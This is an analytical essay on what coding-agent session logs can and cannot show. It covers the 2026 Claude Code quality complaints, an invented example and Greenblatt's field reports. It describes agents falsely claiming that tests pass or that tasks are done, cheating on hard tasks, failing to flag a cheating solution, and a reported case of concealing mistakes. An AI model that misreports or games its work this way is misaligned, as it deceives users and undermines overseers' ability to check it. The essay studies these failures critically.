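# What a single power user's logs can and cannot show about model behaviour

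## What session logs record and what people conclude from them

AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a session log of what the user typed, what the model replied, which tools it called and what those tools returned. A power user uses an AI system far more than most people do, on harder tasks or with more customisation, and so accumulates a lot of these logs. Some power users go through their logs after something has gone wrong and publish what they find. A field report is a published account of model behaviour that draws on the author's ordinary use, whether or not it includes counts. In a large log study, researchers analyse sessions from many users, usually with a language model doing the labelling.

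Claims in field reports range from "the agent did this to me on Tuesday" to "this model is dishonest". The same log can show whether the first claim is true but provide almost no evidence about the second.

### A coding session and its log

*Components of A Coding Agent* (Raschka) defines an agent as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from its environment. The software that runs the loop is the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works at OpenAI. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no further tool calls.

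In an invented session, a developer types, "The date parser rejects 29 February. Fix it and make sure the tests pass." The model generates some reasoning, requests a search for the parser, reads two files and edits one of them. This is the usual order. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that in almost 18,000 sessions collected from open-source developers, agents tend to read and search first, then move on to edits and builds. A test run should come next. The worked example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a request to fix failing tests, both starts and finishes with one. In the invented session, the agent runs no tests but reports, "Fixed the leap-day bug. All tests pass."

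Nothing in the loop that Bolin describes would catch this. Every turn ends with a message to the user, but the main product is often the changed code on disk. The model generates the message like any other text, and the harness does not compare it with the tool results.

The log makes the comparison possible afterwards. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine. According to Anthropic, this includes anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text, so a test run would leave both a command and its output. Claude Code deletes most of these files after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. Willison (2025), a programmer who had 379 MB of these logs by October of that year, called the default "nasty" and published a setting that postpones deletion by 274 years.

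Several things that matter for explaining a failure are missing from the file.

The largest gap in session logs is the model's reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but they receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own logs to read the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The SWE-chat collection has reasoning traces for only about 6,600 of its sessions.

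The log also omits any changes the provider made on its servers that week. It includes only the parts of the project that the agent opened, not the whole repository with its installed packages and test configuration. It doesn't record what the user does or decides outside the chat. Baumann and colleagues note that their measures miss the time users spend reading output and planning instructions. The developer in the example may have run the tests in another window, or decided halfway through that the parser didn't matter.

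A model can take in only so much text at once, so in long sessions harnesses compact the conversation by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Someone who reads the log later can see the developer's request for tests near the top of the file and assume that the model still had it when it wrote the final message, even though the summary may have left it out.

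### The layers between user and model

A deployed coding agent has at least six layers, and any of them could have produced the false report that people attribute to the model.

| Layer | What it is | How it could lead to "All tests pass" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed for this version of the model | Training rewarded reports that looked complete |
| Serving system | The provider's servers and the software that runs the weights on them | A fault degraded the model's output that day |
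| Harness | The loop, its built-in instructions, its tools and its compaction | The summary dropped the request to run the tests |
| Settings | Choice of model, effort level, permissions | A permission rule blocked the test command |
| Project instructions | Standing files such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads in every session | An old line tells agents to skip the slow test suite |
| User messages | What the person types | "Quick, I have a demo in five minutes" |

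The user's typed message is a small part of what reaches the model. Bolin explains that in Codex, the prompt starts with a system message whose content the server controls, along with the tool definitions and the harness's instructions. Next come a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the user and the project, and a note on the working directory. The user's request comes last. Claude Code also adds its own context during a session. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that adds a co-author line to commits, although the user never wrote a rule asking for one. The harness may have supplied that rule.

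An organisation's managed settings generally override the user's own settings file, and a command-line option can override that file for a single session. Two colleagues with identical settings files can therefore be running different configurations without knowing it.

### Six kinds of claim

The developer could make any of the following claims based on the invented session, listed from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most.

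1. In this session, the agent reported that tests passed when it had run none.
2. This happens to me often.
3. It happens to me more than it used to.
4. It happens often to users in general.
5. A particular layer, say the harness, causes it.
6. The model has a lasting disposition to do it.

The order reflects how much evidence each claim needs, but it isn't strict. A developer can sometimes find the cause of a single failure, such as a permission rule that blocks the test command, without knowing how common that failure is.

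A session log is nearly enough to establish that an agent said tests passed without having run them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce Docent Team, 2026) includes a rubric for overselling, where an agent's messages make the work look better or better verified than the evidence in the transcript supports. The rubric's procedure for a "tests pass" claim is to search the transcript for a test run. If there isn't one, the claim is unsupported, whether or not the tests would have passed. The search needs some care, because a build command may run the tests as a side effect, or the agent may have given the job to a subagent whose tool calls stay out of the main conversation. To learn whether the tests would have passed, the developer has to restore the code as it stood and run them. It is harder still to determine whether the false statement was in any sense deliberate,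 because the agent's reasoning is encrypted.

A claim that a failure happens often needs a denominator. If the developer finds 14 false test reports in 200 sessions, the rate is 7% of sessions. But if the agent claimed passing tests in only 70 of those sessions, the rate is 20% of the sessions where the failure could have occurred, which is probably the number the developer cares about. Calculating either figure requires applying one written rule to every session, including the forgettable ones where everything worked. When a user forks a session, Claude Code copies the history into a new session, so a script that doesn't remove duplicates counts the same false report twice.

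Showing a trend requires all of that for two periods, plus some assurance that nothing else changed in between. If the developer spent March on small fixes and April on a large migration, the rate could double even though the model stayed the same. What the logs record can also change. By default, Anthropic's programming interface returns summarised reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6 and empty reasoning fields for Opus 4.7. A developer who logged its responses with thinking enabled for both models would see the visible reasoning fall to zero at the upgrade, regardless of whether the reasoning itself had changed. The 2026 dispute over whether Claude Code had got worse depended on a claim of this type.

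One person's logs, however extensive, cannot show what happens to users in general. That requires applying the same rule to other people's sessions, where there is a trade-off between how many users a dataset covers and how much of their sessions it records. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a week of GitHub Copilot telemetry covering 3.2 million users, but to protect confidentiality they collected no prompts or model output, so they could not have detected a false test report. The Transluce team did have the text, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That figure counts only sessions where the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, so it might well exclude the developer's leap-day bug. It also covers only developers who chose to publish their logs. Baumann and colleagues add that their dataset omits sessions whose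 output the user abandoned entirely, which probably makes agents look more successful than they are. The 1.8% is therefore useful as a sign that the behaviour isn't peculiar to a few complainers. Comparing it with the developer's 20% would not show that the developer is unlucky, because the two figures count different things.

To identify which layer caused the false report, the developer would need to replay the leap-day task with one thing changed, such as the project instructions removed, and do so several times because a model's output varies from run to run. Users can change their own messages, instructions and settings, and to some extent the harness, but not the provider's servers. If the false report still appears after every change the developer can make, the remaining possible causes are the harness, the serving system and the weights, alone or in combination.

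The claim about disposition asks for the most, because it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has yet observed. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) puts the condition this way: a measured disposition describes a model only to the extent that it reproduces itself across items, framings or tasks. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, turned that idea into a procedure. They took 27,803 agent runs from 80 models and 50 harnesses, measured 318 features of how each agent acted and wrote, and statistically removed the average effect of each task and harness. A feature then had to pass three tests. It had to be stable across runs of the same task. Differences between models had to carry over from one kind of task to another. And the feature had to tell models apart, which they measured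 as the share of variance that lies between models:

ICC = σ²(between models) / (σ²(between models) + σ²(within a model))

Only 79 of the 318 features passed. The last test required an ICC of 0.10, so a feature could qualify as a trait even if 90% of its remaining variation was between runs of the same model. A real disposition may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do in a given run. None of the features compares an agent's report with what the agent did, so the study leaves open whether false test reports are a trait of any model. It does show how much data the question requires, since a developer with one model, one harness and one project can't run the second or third test.

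### Why power users' logs attract attention

Despite these limits, people listen to single power users partly because they see many more turns than most users, a turn being one request and all the agent's work on it. In the Copilot data of Liu and colleagues, the median user had 2 sessions and 11 turns in the week, while a user at the 90th percentile had 8 sessions and 74 turns. At those rates, a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred turns would take the median user about nine weeks to encounter, on average, and the heavier user under ten days.

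The median Copilot session in the study lasted 4.2 minutes, but one in ten lasted about three hours or more. Compaction, which can lose earlier instructions, occurred in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens (the word fragments models process). Someone who habitually hands over large jobs will therefore run into lost instructions that most users seldom encounter. People who hand over large jobs don't always have the most sessions. The "deep-loop" users, 9.2% of the total, had a median of just 2 sessions in the week, but a median of 20 tool calls per turn.

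Users also differ in how well they spot errors. "All tests pass" looks the same whether or not it is true, and Baumann and colleagues observe that users typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output. An expert who inspects it will find failures that other people had but never noticed.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is a field report with all of these features. Greenblatt describes agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that stop early on large tasks and claim to have finished. He also warns that he works on very difficult tasks with long autonomous runs, which likely makes such behaviour "more common and/or more visible" than it is in typical use. If this way of working makes the behaviour more common, his experience overstates what ordinary users face, but if it only makes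 the behaviour more visible, ordinary users face it about as often and are missing it. No number of his own sessions can show which is true. Someone would have to check ordinary users' sessions as closely as he checks his.

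## One engineer's logs and the 2026 Claude Code complaints

In March and April 2026, many people complained that Claude Code had got worse, and one complaint included far more data than the rest. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, opened issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub bug tracker with an analysis of 6,852 session files. Three weeks later, Anthropic published its own account of what had gone wrong, which allows a comparison between what one user inferred from logs and what the developer found internally.

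### Whose logs they were

The logged sessions were almost certainly Ben Vanik's, although most coverage attributes them to Laurenzo, who works with him on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI models. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary from 7 April, describes her auditing files "on her own machine". But Vanik posted the full analysis on his own GitHub page as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". In *Issue*, the Hacker News thread about the complaint, a user called noxa linked to a script on Vanik's page and said he had written the report.

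Laurenzo wrote as "we" in the issue, and vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* describes the two of them running the sessions together. But the analysis refers throughout to one user with one subscription. Laurenzo was a colleague who saw the same decline, but there is only one set of logs.

### What Vanik measured

The files cover four projects from 30 January to 1 April and contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which hold the reasoning the model generates before it replies or calls a tool. Vanik labelled the first two weeks "good", about the next three weeks "transition" and the period from 8 March "degraded".

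| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reads per edit is a sensible measure. An agent that edits a function without reading the surrounding code is more likely to break something, and a script can count reads and edits without anyone judging quality.

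Two further findings got the most attention. Vanik estimated that the median length of a thinking block had fallen by about 70%. A script he had written to catch the agent making excuses had fired 173 times since 8 March and never before then.

Vanik based his explanation on the disappearance of the text of thinking blocks from his logs, which began on 5 March and was complete by 12 March. More than half of the blocks were blank on 8 March, the day someone else had independently reported a drop in quality. He concluded that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and hidden the evidence, and that with less reasoning the model edited before researching.

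### The baseline

In a note at the top of the analysis, Vanik says that Claude had deleted his January logs, which held the bulk of his work. January "was what I expect", he writes, and February "started sliding". The period he labels "good" therefore falls almost entirely in February, when, by his own account, the decline began.

That period also contains few edits. Vanik lists 72 edits without a recent read, or 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 for 8–23 March by the same calculation. Edits from one session tend to resemble each other (the problem of clustering), so 1,160 may be too few, though it would be plenty if each edit were independent. A single long session spent reading unfamiliar code could shift the ratio for the whole fortnight.

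February's records also look incomplete. Vanik's cost table lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally triggers at least one request. In March, it lists 5,701 prompts and 119,341 requests, or about 21 requests per prompt. The percentages in another of his tables imply about 16,000 tool calls in the "good" fortnight alone, roughly ten for every request he records in January and February combined. Either most of the requests are missing or the tool-call figures include copies of the same sessions.

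The output figures are odd too. Vanik credits February's requests with 191,000 lines of merged code, but the table lists only 0.97 million output tokens for them. That is about five tokens per line, even if the model wrote nothing else. The deleted January sessions may have produced much of that code.

The gap in the February logs undermines one of Vanik's most quoted conclusions. Recorded requests rose 80-fold from February to March. He attributed a five- to tenfold increase to running more agents and the rest to degraded agents wasting effort, but the requests missing from February also make the rise look larger than it was.

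Vanik says his way of working changed at the same time. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of IREE. In early March he ran between five and ten or more, across ten projects. After 8 March he went back to supervising single sessions. Each of the three periods therefore has its own mix of tasks, and an agent starting a new project has less existing code to read than one extending an old compiler. Subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for research or review, made 26% of the requests in March. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, a script that checks only the main agent's history would count an edit without a read. Vanik doesn't say how he handled this.

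A commenter in the *Issue* thread suggested that dozens of agents committing over 100,000 lines in a weekend might have left a codebase that no agent could maintain. Nobody has tested this, but it would produce a decline that started after the big merge and steadily worsened.

Most of the fall in Vanik's ratio of reads to edits had already happened two weeks before any thinking text disappeared. The weekly ratio starts at 21.8, though that figure covers only three days because the logs start on a Friday. It drops to 6.3 and then 5.2, reaches 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and stays between 1.6 and 3.2 until the logs end. Even using Vanik's own periods, 3.8 points of the 4.6-point drop between "good" and "degraded" had been lost by the transition.

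The comparison between the transition and the period after 8 March is more reliable, since each has more than 14,000 edits. It shows a further moderate decline, with edits without a recent read rising from 24.2% to 33.7%. The change in working habits still makes this decline harder to interpret.

### Rates and denominators

Several of Vanik's other measures count events per 1,000 tool calls, which exaggerates their growth. As the agent read less, tool calls per edit fell from about 14 to 6.5. Anything that happened at a constant rate per edit would therefore appear to double.

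Dividing by edits instead changes the results a good deal. Visible self-corrections rise by about 18%, rather than the original 156%. The agent's use of the word "simplest", which Vanik treats as a symptom of choosing the easy fix, falls by about a fifth. User interrupts still roughly triple, but someone running ten agents unattended seldom interrupts them, and Vanik was watching more closely once he had gone back to single sessions.

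Vanik also analysed his own prompts. The frequency of "simplest" in them rose by 642%, a figure that several articles repeated. Given the word totals he reports, this corresponds to 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. His ratio of positive to negative words fell from 4.4 to 3.0, which is good evidence that he was less happy but doesn't show whether the agent had changed. Another user in the *Issue* thread found twice as many expletives per message in his own recent logs and commented, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has."

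### The phrase-catching script

Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small scripts that run at set moments. Vanik's hook runs whenever the agent is about to stop. It searches the agent's last message for about 50 phrases, such as "not caused by my changes", "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and sends a correction telling the agent, for instance, that sessions are unlimited and it should continue working.

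The jump from zero to 173 hook firings is the most striking result in the analysis but the weakest evidence of a change, because a hook can't fire before someone installs it and Vanik gives no installation date. The first firings he lists are from 8 March, the day he says the decline began. If he wrote the script that day or shortly before, the February count had to be zero.

He also writes that he added every phrase after a specific incident. Some of those incidents must then have happened before the hook could record them, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that there were no violations before 8 March "in the entire history". Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would help check this. A Hacker News user called kator ran such a search on 80 of his own sessions but didn't share the counts. Vanik had the February files but doesn't report searching them for the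 phrases.

The hook can misfire too. It matches "existing bug" anywhere in the message, so an agent that reports "I fixed the existing bug" triggers it. "Getting long" would match a remark that a function is getting long. The correction for "pre-existing" attributes any failure to the agent's own work, which will sometimes be false. Vanik doesn't say how many of the firings he read to check whether the agent was making excuses.

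The totals also differ, with Vanik's five categories adding up to 149 firings and his daily counts to 176. The daily counts stop on 25 March, a week before the logs do. The hook's records still show that agents often produced such phrases in March, but they can't show whether agents did so less in February.

### Estimating thoughts from their signatures

A thinking block keeps its encrypted signature even when its text is blank. In 7,146 blocks that had both, Vanik found a correlation of 0.971 between signature length and text length. He used this to estimate how long the later, blank blocks would have been.

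By this estimate, the median block was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March, when all the text was gone. The method is clever and probably good enough to detect a fall this large, if Anthropic didn't change how it makes signatures.

The estimates undercut his explanation, though. Most of the fall in thinking length came in February and the rest by 5 March, while nearly all the text was still visible. When the text disappeared, the median length did not fall further and, if anything, rose slightly.

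A median over blocks is also a poor guide to how much reasoning hard problems receive. If a model starts reasoning briefly on easy turns, the median drops even when hard turns get as much reasoning as before. Turns with no reasoning, which became important later in the dispute, presumably leave no block to measure, so the median excludes them.

Vanik also argued that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to server load. The longest hourly median was 2.6 times the shortest before the text disappeared and 8.8 times afterwards. The larger ratio comes from 1 a.m., which has 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which has 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

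### The model as analyst

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis of its own logs at Vanik's request. If the model had become careless, its analysis needed extra checking. Vanik joked about this, saying that any mistakes were there because Anthropic no longer let Claude think.

The text has other mistakes besides the totals that don't match. It gives 5 p.m. as the worst hour for thinking, although the table has a lower figure for 7 p.m., and it marks the wrong week as the lowest for reads per edit. It puts the number of concurrent sessions at "50+" in one place and "5-10+" in another. These errors are small, and a script counts reads and edits equally well whoever wrote it. The larger problem is that the text presents each symptom as a predictable consequence of reduced reasoning. It barely mentions that the work, the surviving logs or the person might have changed, even though Vanik's own tables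 contain evidence of such changes.

The analysis closes with a note in Claude's voice, which ends, "Please give me back my ability to think." This isn't testimony, because Claude admits in the same note that it cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. Claude also wrote the plea after working through a file of its user's complaints, when it already knew the user's theory.

### Cherny's reply

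Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 6 April on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He wrote that the text was missing because of a change that affected only the display. He said Claude Code had stopped requesting summaries of the model's thinking, which saved time, but the thinking continued as before. Users could restore the summaries with a setting. He added that a model analysing local logs might not account for thinking that had taken place but appeared in the logs as blank blocks.

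Cherny offered two changes to explain the drop in thinking length. Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, where the model determines how long to reason, on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. The default effort level, which sets how much reasoning the model does in general, went from high to medium on 3 March. He described both as February changes, but the second came too late to explain the drop to 720 characters by late February. It could account for at most the smaller drop in the first days of March.

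Cherny's explanation may not have applied to Vanik. Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings had changed the behaviour in her team's testing, and according to *The Claude Code Nerf* the team had been running at maximum effort for some time. In the *Issue* thread, noxa wrote that the trouble persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings had been in use since early February, neither of Cherny's changes could account for the logs. Vanik's analysis doesn't record which settings applied on which dates, so outsiders can't tell whether they were.

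Anthropic closed the issue, and Cherny described it to a critic as "a fairly clear default effort issue". Hours later he had reason to think that the default effort setting didn't explain everything. Another user, JamesSwift, had sent in the identifiers of five bad sessions. Cherny read the transcripts and checked Anthropic's records, which showed high effort on every request. The agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and part of a commit identifier, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off.

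JamesSwift did so and soon posted more failures. He didn't switch the setting on and off in random order, as he would have in an n-of-one trial, and a few bad sessions prove little about a change that might only make them less frequent. But with the identifiers for his five sessions, Cherny could look up the settings and the amount of reasoning for the exact turns that failed. Nobody could do that with the totals Vanik had published from 6,852 sessions.

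### Anthropic's postmortem

On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic said the API and the servers running the model were unaffected. Faults in its infrastructure had caused an earlier round of complaints in August and September 2025.

The first change lowered the default effort level. Anthropic dates it to 4 March, a day later than Cherny does. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Internal tests had found medium effort slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box, and most users kept the new default. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

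The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit on later turns. On 26 March Anthropic shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the update cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

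The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Comparing the dates with Vanik's logs, which end on 1 April, gives the following.

| Change | In force | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
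| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium effort by default | 4 March–7 April | Four weeks, but only for sessions on the default |
| Reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March–10 April | The last seven days, for sessions left idle |
| Limits on message length | 16–20 April | None |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the postmortem doesn't verify everything in the GitHub report, but that the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes. That overstates the match for these logs. One cause came after the last session, and another, the idle-session bug, affected only the final week. All the hook firings that Vanik lists came before that bug existed, so of the three causes only the effort default could explain them, and his team says it had overridden that setting.

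Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after the postmortem, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the harness and that the models were not to blame. This is true of the complaints as a whole. Vanik correctly suspected that the product had got worse for some users and that the cause lay somewhere between him and the model, but his logs are mostly evidence of something else.

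Anthropic also admitted being slow to see the problem. It began looking into reports in early March and at first struggled to tell them from the usual variation in feedback. In its words, "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified". The idle-session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own staff, some of whom were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments helped to mask the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

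MarginLab's independent daily benchmark of Claude Code also missed the decline. It still showed a normal status on 6 April, when the lower default and the idle-session bug were both active. Users leave sessions idle and return to them later, but a benchmark presumably doesn't, so users were finding a fault that the tests couldn't trigger. Anthropic credited the fixes to those who had sent feedback from the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

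Some users suspected a deliberate cut to save computing power. Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), and the postmortem states that the company never intentionally degrades its models. Vanik's logs can't establish motive. Only his hourly figures bear on it, and they don't show rationing.

### The decline in February

Vanik's reads per edit fell between the end of January and the middle of February, before any of the three causes had begun. Adaptive thinking is one possible cause, since it started on 9 February, during the decline, and Cherny accepted that it would have affected thinking length. But the ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 by the week before it started, and noxa says he had turned adaptive thinking off, at least at some point.

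Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so the earliest sessions in the "good" period must have run on an older model. Vanik's tables don't separate the two models. Some of what he measured as one model getting worse may have been a difference between two models, one of which read more before it edited.

The change may have gone beyond his own projects. A Hacker News commenter noticed in MarginLab's graphs that the benchmark's input tokens had roughly halved between early February and mid-March, while output tokens stayed about level. This would fit with agents reading fewer files on the same kind of task. However, it is one person's reading of a graph, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of adaptive thinking. The benchmark's pass rate had barely moved, so reading less may not have done much harm on tasks of that size.

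The missing logs and the change of projects could still account for part of Vanik's decline, or for most of it.

| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code got worse for some users in March and April | Confirmed | Anthropic found three product changes that lowered quality |
| Claude Code was reasoning less by default from early March | Confirmed | The default effort level was medium from 4 March to 7 April; Vanik's team says it used maximum effort |
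| Hiding the thinking text went with a cut in thinking | Wrong about the cause | Cherny says only the display changed, and Vanik's estimates show no drop at that point |
| Degraded agents caused most of the 80-fold rise in requests | Wrong about the cause, at least in part | February's count is incomplete, and Vanik was running many more agents |
| Thinking blocks became about 70% shorter | Still unexplained | Most of the fall came in February; adaptive thinking is the likeliest cause if it was on |
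| The agent began making excuses on 8 March | Still unexplained | The hook has no known installation date, and Vanik reports no search of earlier sessions |
| The agent read less before editing from mid-February | Still unexplained | The decline predates all three causes; a new model, adaptive thinking, different work and missing logs are all possible |

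## Other reports from one user or a handful

The claims that a report from one person or a small group can support depend largely on how its cases were chosen. Vanik analysed his logs because he already believed that Claude Code had got worse. Ryan Greenblatt wrote down what had gone wrong while he was using agents on difficult tasks. One developer searched their own sessions for moments when they had corrected the agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a month of transcripts from seven of its staff, whether or not anything had gone wrong in them. A Stanford-led group asked for chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them.

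### Greenblatt's account of overselling

Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research relies on a series of incidents and contains almost no counts. Some incidents are described in enough detail that anyone with the transcript could check them. In one, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs while it waits, and to make it interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still called the old ones, and the agent added no way to interrupt it. The agent's summary called this an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

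Running the tests would settle the leap-day example, but it would not have exposed this failure. The existing tests still passed, because the code they ran hadn't changed. To see the problem, someone had to know what the tests covered and what Greenblatt had wanted.

In another incident, an agent ran a script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. On a third occasion, he had a model merge several competing solutions to a problem and describe how they differed. One solution had got its high score by blatantly cheating. The model didn't flag this, and he wasted time tuning the merged version.

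In all three cases the agent acknowledged the problem when Greenblatt asked about it. He takes these admissions as a hint that the model may have known at some level, though he says this is unclear. The transcript can't show whether it did, because a model that hadn't noticed the problem could give the same answer after rereading its work.

He also describes trying to stop the behaviour. He gave the agent a checklist to complete before finishing, then a second agent to review its work, then a hook that let it stop only after it had output a sentence declaring the task thoroughly complete. Sometimes it output the sentence when the task was not thoroughly complete. These cases are unusually clear evidence, because a script can find the sentence and a reviewer can compare it with the work. But an ordinary user's set-up never requires such a declaration, so the hook creates some of the occasions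 for a false one.

Greenblatt gives only one failure rate from his own use, for cheating by Opus 4.6. In the longer discussion of that model, Redwood Research reports that it cheated "well over 50%" of the time on some kinds of very hard task that no program can grade cleanly. Greenblatt doesn't give the number of runs and isn't sure how far the figure applies to other work.

Greenblatt saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but his work had shifted towards tasks where cheating is more likely at about the time the newer model came out. Vanik's comparison has the same flaw, but Greenblatt acknowledges his. He also saw fewer tasks left badly unfinished by Opus 4.6, and attributes most of that to its larger context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The agents tended to quit after a lot of work, and they quit later with a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000.

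The essay therefore supports the claim that agents oversold their work in particular sessions, and that this happened to Greenblatt often. It doesn't establish a trend or show how common the problem is among users in general, which Transluce measured later. Greenblatt expects the problem to be rarer for people who work closely with an agent on typical software tasks. He guesses that it arose because training rewarded work that looked good on tasks where graders couldn't easily tell whether it was good. He saw the early stopping with Claude Code's default set-up as well as with his own software, so his software is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The weights, the harness and the kind of task remain possible causes.

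Greenblatt cares about such unusual use because he expects AI companies to hand much of their safety research over to AI systems, and that research is open-ended and hard to check. His tasks resemble it more than routine coding does, so his sessions may be a poor sample of what users did in early 2026 but a better guide to the use that worries him. He argues that agents which only appear to succeed would slow safety research more than other work and make it harder to notice that the research was bad. He thinks the same tendency in a more capable model could grow into tampering with the evidence people use to judge the model.

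He also made a prediction that others can check. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. The prediction is about tasks that are as hard for the models available then as his were for Opus 4.6. Rerunning his old tasks on a new model therefore wouldn't test it.

### The reply from an AI company employee

An employee of an AI company wrote a long reply in the comments on the Redwood Research essay. He was almost certainly Sam Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Another commenter calls him Sam, he mentions having read a draft, and Greenblatt thanks Marks among the people he consulted.

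Marks wrote that he had known about these behaviours, but the essay convinced him they were somewhat more common than he had thought. He also thought Greenblatt's way of working, with very hard tasks and agents that rely heavily on criticising their own output, "more reliably elicits" them than most of the use he had seen. He first said he hadn't underrated their importance, then corrected this to say he probably had.

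Marks's main objection was about failures that hadn't appeared. He suggested that someone could write a companion essay called "Current AIs seem pretty aligned to me", listing behaviours that people had once thought plausible in models this capable, such as strategically seeking power, subverting their own training or taking deliberate steps to hide mistakes. Marks thought that current models did none of these, and that people who treat each new failure as bad news should also treat these absences as good news.

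Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought the good news was small, because he had never expected models at this level to scheme. He reconstructed his earlier estimate as about 2%. People who agree that the absence of visible scheming is evidence can still disagree about how much it matters, because its effect depends on their earlier estimates. If a scheming model would leave visible evidence half of the time, seeing none would lower an estimate of 2% to about 1% and an estimate of 30% to about 18%.

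He hadn't seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 make a serious effort to cover up a mistake, but he wasn't confident that anyone would notice if models did so very rarely. Anthropic had found such concealment in an early version of a later model, Mythos Preview. He also thought that some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly hard about how a grader would score them.

A failure's absence from one user's logs is stronger evidence when the failure is easy to notice. Greenblatt says he has seen only a little of agents deleting files or using credentials they shouldn't. He would probably have noticed, so this is decent evidence that it was uncommon in his work. His logs are much weaker evidence about failures in which the agent hides something.

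### A catalogue of 95 corrections

Another 2026 report is based on logs rather than recollection. Its author is a developer who builds agent systems for a living and uses Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, every day. The developer had noticed agents pushing to finish when the work wasn't right, named this "completion-pressure misalignment", and tried to measure it in 4,674 sessions from about 45 projects.

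Two Claude models searched for moments when the developer had corrected the agent, with corrections ranging from a flat "no" to a terse instruction to read the documentation. Anything either model found became a candidate. The developer then read the candidates and sorted the real failures into seven categories drawn from the corrections themselves. This produced 95 verified events from 29 of the most active sessions.

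In a second experiment, the developer removed the corrections and tested whether Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model, could detect from the agent's behaviour alone that something was going wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the agent did | Events | Caught by Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed to have finished when it hadn't | 28 | 16 |
| Ignored an answer that was in the project's documents | 27 | 9 |
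| Explained a test failure without investigating it | 13 | 7 |
| Broke the project's established design | 9 | 2 |
| Was careless with security, for example by committing passwords | 8 | 3 |
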